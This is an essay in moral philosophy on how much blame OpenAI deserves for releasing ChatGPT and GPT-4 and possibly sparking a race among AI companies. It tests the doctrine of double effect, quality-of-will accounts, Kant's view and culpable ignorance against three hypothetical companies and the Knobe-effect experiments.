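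Mixed motives also affect how far we should trust OpenAI's judgment. The claim that early release did enough good to justify the race depended on estimates that nobody could check, and the people who made them stood to gain if the claim was accepted. They may have been entirely honest, but neither they nor anyone else could tell how much their interests affected their reasoning. For the same reason, we don't let a judge decide a case involving a company whose shares she owns, even if she is honest. OpenAI could not hand over its decision as easily as a judge can, but it could have given outsiders more say over GPT-4 or required stronger evidence before accepting a conclusion that served its interests.

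## How far good intentions reduce blame for a wrong decision

Suppose OpenAI sincerely wanted to protect people when it released GPT-4, but the release was still wrong because the company could have waited until September with little loss to anyone. The doctrine of double effect can't justify the release in that case, but that doesn't settle how much blame OpenAI deserves.

A good intention probably reduces the blame for a wrong decision, though it doesn't make the decision less wrong. It removes the blame entirely only if the company also formed its beliefs with enough care.

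### Three companies

Three hypothetical AI companies each operate in a separate copy of the world, so they don't compete with one another. Haven wants to give society time to prepare for powerful AI. Ledger wants to make money. Spur wants a race because its founders want to see AGI in their lifetimes and don't care who builds it or how carefully.

In a hypothetical case, three companies have each finished the same chatbot by March and hired the same forecasters. The forecasters put the chance that a company's launch sets off a dangerous race at 30% in March and 20% in September. They expect the public to learn a lot from a March launch and almost as much from a September one. All three companies could wait, and should, but they launch in March.

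Thomson would say that the three launches are equally wrong. In *Self-Defense* (1991) she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on his intention, as if he had to look into his own mind to find out whether he may drop the bombs. In her other example, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys her what he thinks is poison, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. He may give it to her because she needs it to live, though he is gravely at fault for doing so with the intention of hastening her death.

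Similarly, if a director of Ledger had asked a friend in February whether the company could launch, the friend would have asked about the forecast and what would be lost by waiting, rather than whether she was thinking of schools or the share price.

Thomson thinks the doctrine of double effect fails if intentions don't affect what people are permitted to do. But she allows in a footnote that someone could use the distinction between intended and foreseen harm to judge fault instead, and she thinks some of Anscombe's remarks could be read that way. OpenAI then couldn't use the doctrine to justify its decision, but it could still say that it deserves less blame because it never wanted a race.

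The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely agrees with Thomson. In *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), he explains that the opposite view is tempting because two questions are easily confused. One is which considerations count for and against an act, and the other is whether the person deciding gave them their proper weight. If I break a promise to make money, the act is wrong because I had promised, and it would be just as wrong if I had broken the promise out of laziness. A critic can also fairly say that I was wrong to put my profit first, but that is a criticism of how I decided. In the same way, the extra risk and the ease of waiting made all three launches wrong, and Haven's good intention is relevant only when we ask how well Haven decided.

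An example in Sharifzadeh's *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics* (2022) suggests that a company may not need a good intention to act rightly. Jones sees a terrorist about to blow himself up in a crowded market and tackles him, and the terrorist dies in the struggle. Jones only wanted the government's reward. The usual version of double effect requires him to intend the good effect, so it would condemn him, which is hard to believe. Sharifzadeh proposes that Jones doesn't have to intend the good effect, as long as he doesn't intend the bad one. If that is right, Ledger could launch purely for money and do nothing wrong, provided the launch met the doctrine's other conditions. Ledger's launch doesn't meet them, and Haven's fails for the same reason.

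### Cases where the reason makes the act wrong

Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes matter indirectly. Suppose I tell a close friend my strategy for winning an election, and she secretly plans to run for the same post. She wrongs me by letting me go on, because I am confiding in her only because I assume she is on my side. Similarly, if Ledger told teachers and officials that it was launching to help them prepare, and they gave it advice for that reason, it would wrong them in a way that Haven would not. But the wrong is misleading people, and Ledger could avoid it by admitting that it was after their money.

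Some acts seem to be wrong because of the intention itself. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, imagines a speaker who tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent competition threw you out in disgust. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but the speaker tells it purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks that anyone who understands this already knows why it is wrong, and that it would be a mistake to look for a deeper explanation that leaves out the speaker's purpose.

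This is a good objection to Scanlon, but it matters little for a product launch. When someone is deliberately humiliated, the intent to humiliate her is part of what she suffers. But someone harmed because a rival skipped its safety tests suffers the same harm whether Spur wanted the race or Haven merely allowed it.

Cavanaugh defends the older view with an argument about professional duties. Thomson describes a patient in great pain who desperately wants an injection that will relieve the pain but also kill him. The only available doctor would give it out of revenge. Thomson thinks the doctor may go ahead, although her reason shows something bad about her. In *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* (2016), Cavanaugh replies that a doctor's job includes relieving pain, and that she is supposed to act for that purpose. Cavanaugh thinks a doctor who has come to hate her patient too much to want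 to relieve his pain has put herself in a moral dilemma.

OpenAI's stated mission commits it to making AGI benefit all of humanity, while Ledger never promised to act for anybody's benefit. If OpenAI had launched only for money, it might have failed in a duty that Ledger never took on. Its staff and supporters would then have reason to feel betrayed, but the launch would be no more dangerous to everyone else.

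### What an act shows about the people who did it

The three launches are equally wrong, but few people would feel the same about all three companies. Scanlon's later book *Moral Dimensions* (2008) explains this by distinguishing whether an act is permissible from what the act means, and says that the meaning depends on the agent's reasons. Gibbard's review, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the publicity. The tyrant does what he should, but the man has little reason to be grateful.

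On Scanlon's account, as Lillehammer describes it, blaming someone means concluding that her reasons reveal attitudes that damage her relations with others, and changing one's own attitude to her accordingly. For example, a friendship might become an arrangement of mutual convenience. An official who thought all three companies should have waited might still trust Haven to report its next forecast honestly, but she would want an outsider to check Ledger's forecast and would treat Spur as an opponent.

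The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave attitudes a central place in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way I won't resent the accident. Later philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, developed this into the view that blame depends on the "quality of will" an act shows. On this view, people deserve blame for wanting something bad and for caring too little about something important.

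On this view, Spur is the worst of the three because it wants the race and doesn't care whom it endangers. Ledger is indifferent to the danger. Haven does care, which counts in its favour, but it may not have cared enough to accept a six-month delay that it could have withstood. How much blame Haven deserves therefore depends on why it didn't wait. Its launch may show no lack of concern if it sincerely believed that people would need every month of practice they could get, but if it was merely impatient, it cared too little about society to accept an inconvenience.

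Quality-of-will accounts can assign too little blame to zealots. A founder who gambles with everyone's safety because he loves humanity and wants to save it has plenty of good will, but I would feel safer with Ledger. Perhaps the founder cares too little about the people he puts at risk, but he would sincerely deny it.

The American criminal law theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that a person is culpable when she chooses to impose a risk on others for reasons that don't justify it. In their view, the Model Penal Code's categories of purpose, knowledge and recklessness are all versions of this one fault. A driver who drives at ninety miles an hour to get a bleeding child to hospital may be blameless, while one who does so to catch the start of a film is not, even if the risk to other drivers is the same.

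Each of the three companies raised the chance of a dangerous race by ten percentage points. It seems fairer to judge them by the reasons they acted on than by every reason they knew of. All three had read that the public would learn from the chatbot, so counting every known reason would make them equally culpable. But Haven took the risk for something valuable, Ledger took it for revenue, and Spur took it because it wanted the race. Ledger deserves little credit for what the public learned, because it would have launched even if nobody had learned anything.

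Alexander and Ferzan also think that luck doesn't affect culpability. Haven wouldn't be more culpable just because its rivals happened to panic and Ledger's didn't. They also don't think people are culpable for risks that never crossed their minds. For example, they conclude that parents who leave a small child in the bath, get distracted by their dinner guests and forget are not culpable for the child's drowning.

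This standard seems too lenient. Under it, OpenAI would deserve no blame for the race after ChatGPT if nobody there had thought about the danger, although it could still deserve some for GPT-4. Forgetting a danger often shows a lack of concern about it, and OpenAI had reason to remember this one because it had been writing about competitive races since 2018.

### Answering for everything that follows

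In 1797 Immanuel Kant defended a much harsher rule in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He held that a liar must answer for the results of the lie "however good his intentions may be", even if he couldn't have foreseen them. The French writer Benjamin Constant had attacked the idea that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Kant stood by that idea. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, but your friend has slipped away without your noticing. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thought others could justly accuse you of causing the death, because if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

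Anscombe similarly holds people responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, and she adds that they get no credit for the good consequences. Since we are assuming that the launch was wrong, Haven would be responsible for the whole race, just as Spur would, and would get no credit for anything the public learned.

Klampfer's *Should We Consult Kant When Assessing Agent's Moral Responsibility for Harm?* rejects Kant's position because it ignores two things that most people think usually reduce responsibility: a lack of control over the result, and other people's free decisions coming between the act and the harm. Both help all three companies, since a race needs rivals who choose to join it. Kant's own reason for the rule was that contracts would be worthless if people could lie when it suited them. That reason also doesn't fit a launch very well, since Haven told no lie.

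Klampfer also quotes a passage from Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* that is less favorable to Haven. Kant said that we are accountable for the consequences if we do less or more than our duty, but not if we do exactly what it requires. Nobody had required Haven to prepare society for AGI. On this view, Haven is accountable for the results because it volunteered, even if the launch was permissible, though it would also get credit for the good results.

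Kant is surely too hard on someone who lies to the murderer at the door, but part of his rule is worth keeping. A wrongdoer should answer for the kind of harm that made her act wrong, even if it happens in a way she did not expect. The race was the reason the three companies should have waited, so they should answer for a rival that cuts corners, even in ways the forecasters never thought of. They needn't answer for a rival's engineer who crashes his car on the way to an emergency meeting. A good intention affects how harshly we should judge Haven for the harms it has to answer for, but not which harms those are.

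### Honest mistakes

Haven's best excuse is that it honestly believed the launch would protect people on balance. It can't claim to have been mistaken about the risk of a race, because it had read the forecast. But it may have overestimated how much society would do with six extra months of experience, or thought that a benefit of that size was worth a ten-point risk.

Gideon Rosen, an American philosopher, argued in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003) and a later paper that ignorance excuses far more often than we think. His argument runs roughly as follows:

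1. A person who does wrong because she is ignorant is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure to find things out or think them through.
3. She is to blame for that failure only if she knew at the time that she was neglecting her duty, or was to blame for not knowing it.
4. If we trace the blame back far enough, we must therefore come to a moment when she knowingly did something wrong.

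Rosen thought we can rarely be sure that someone knowingly failed to do what they believed they should, and so can rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame. If he is right, critics of ChatGPT would need to find somebody at OpenAI who thought the company ought to ask how Google would react and then didn't ask.

The philosopher Holly Smith described a simpler case in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which blinds the baby. He didn't know that it would, but he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals. Most people would blame him for not reading them, even if he never admitted to himself that he was neglecting his duty. It is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the blindness.

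Rosen's critics dispute his claim that people are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point. In "Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance" (2008), William FitzPatrick used the example of Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter may sincerely think his way of doing business is acceptable, but he could have learned better and didn't, because he was arrogant and dismissive of people who disagreed with him. FitzPatrick thinks we can reasonably expect people not to let such vices keep them ignorant. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman goes further and denies that false moral beliefs excuse wrongdoing at all, because a person who holds them may be failing to care about what matters.

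FitzPatrick's answer seems right to me, at least for companies. A company can appoint someone to look for its mistakes, and it has more reason to do so when a mistake would endanger many people, when someone has already warned it, or when the belief is profitable. Haven's belief that its own product protects society is very convenient for it. Haven would deserve little or no blame for being wrong if it had asked a few people with nothing to gain whether the benefit was worth the risk, and they had agreed that it was. If it asked only its own executives, its honesty would reduce the blame but not remove it.

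By this standard, OpenAI's ignorance about competitors only partly excuses its release of ChatGPT. With GPT-4 it did ask about the risk, but it published no similar forecast of how much better prepared society would be if the release came in March rather than September. A company that believed in early release was more likely to fool itself about this benefit than about the risk.

### Whether professing concern makes things worse

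A company that warns about a danger and then goes ahead can look worse than one that never mentioned it, partly because its warnings show that it knew the risk, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4.

But this makes a company more blameworthy only in comparison with one that knew less. Haven, Ledger and Spur all read the same forecast. If Haven published it and Ledger kept it private, publishing would make Haven's blame easier to prove, but no greater. Haven would deserve a little credit, because other people could use the warning.

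Professing concern can make a company more blameworthy if people rely on what it says. Suppose legislators hold off on a law because Haven has told them it will slow down if a race begins. If Haven then sees a race beginning and carries on, it has broken its promise to them as well as endangered the public. Ledger, which promised nothing, has only endangered the public. Haven's good intention does little to reduce its blame here, because the legislators relied on what it said it would do.

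OpenAI promised to change its plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. This promise could add to its blame if others relied on it, but that would be hard to show because the promise was so vague.

### What people blame in practice

Philosophers have also studied how people judge such cases. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Knobe later described the other version as the same, except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't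 care about that either.

Most people who read about harm (82%) said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about help (77%) said that he had *not* helped it intentionally. Knobe also asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the main character deserved in this story and a similar one about a lieutenant and his soldiers. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

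The chairman is very similar to Ledger. Any philosopher would class a race as a side effect of Ledger's launch, but most people would probably say that Ledger started the race intentionally, and they would give Ledger little credit for what the public learned. In this respect, people's judgments of an indifferent businessman are close to those that follow from Anscombe's rule.

It is less clear why they do. A review called *The Knobe Effect* divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) offers one of the first kind, suggesting that people see the harm as something the chairman knowingly accepts in exchange for his profit. Machery tested this with a story about a man who orders a large smoothie, hears that it now costs a dollar more, says he doesn't care, and buys it anyway.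 Nearly everybody said that he had paid the extra dollar intentionally, although nobody in the story had done anything wrong. If Machery is right, we can infer little about how bad a side effect is from people calling it intentional.

Haven is less like the chairman, because it would regret a race. "The Folk Strike Back" (Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian, 2008) describes a closer case, in which a city planner wants to clean up toxic waste and knows that his programme will put people out of work. He feels terrible about this but goes ahead. Most participants said that he had not increased unemployment intentionally. The planner has both a better aim and more regret than the chairman, so the comparison doesn't show whether the aim or the regret made people more lenient.

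An older experiment varied only the motive. In "Culpable Causation and the Psychology of Blame" (1992), the psychologist Mark Alicke described a young man who drives home too fast and has an accident that injures someone. Some people read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine were more likely to call him the main cause of the accident.

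A good motive seems to reduce the blame people give, but Alicke's result is a reason to distrust their judgments. A driver's motive, whether to hide cocaine or a present, doesn't affect how his car brakes. In the same way, people may conclude that OpenAI did little to cause the race because they think it meant well, or that it caused all of it because they think it was greedy, without having looked at what Google was doing.

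These experiments can't establish how much blame anyone deserves. If 82% of people in a park think the chairman acted intentionally, they may be right or they may just dislike him, and surveying more people wouldn't settle which. The stories also leave out less harmful alternatives, which matter a good deal to OpenAI's case. The city planner has no gentler way to clean up the waste, but Haven could have waited until September, and people might be less moved by its regret if they knew that.
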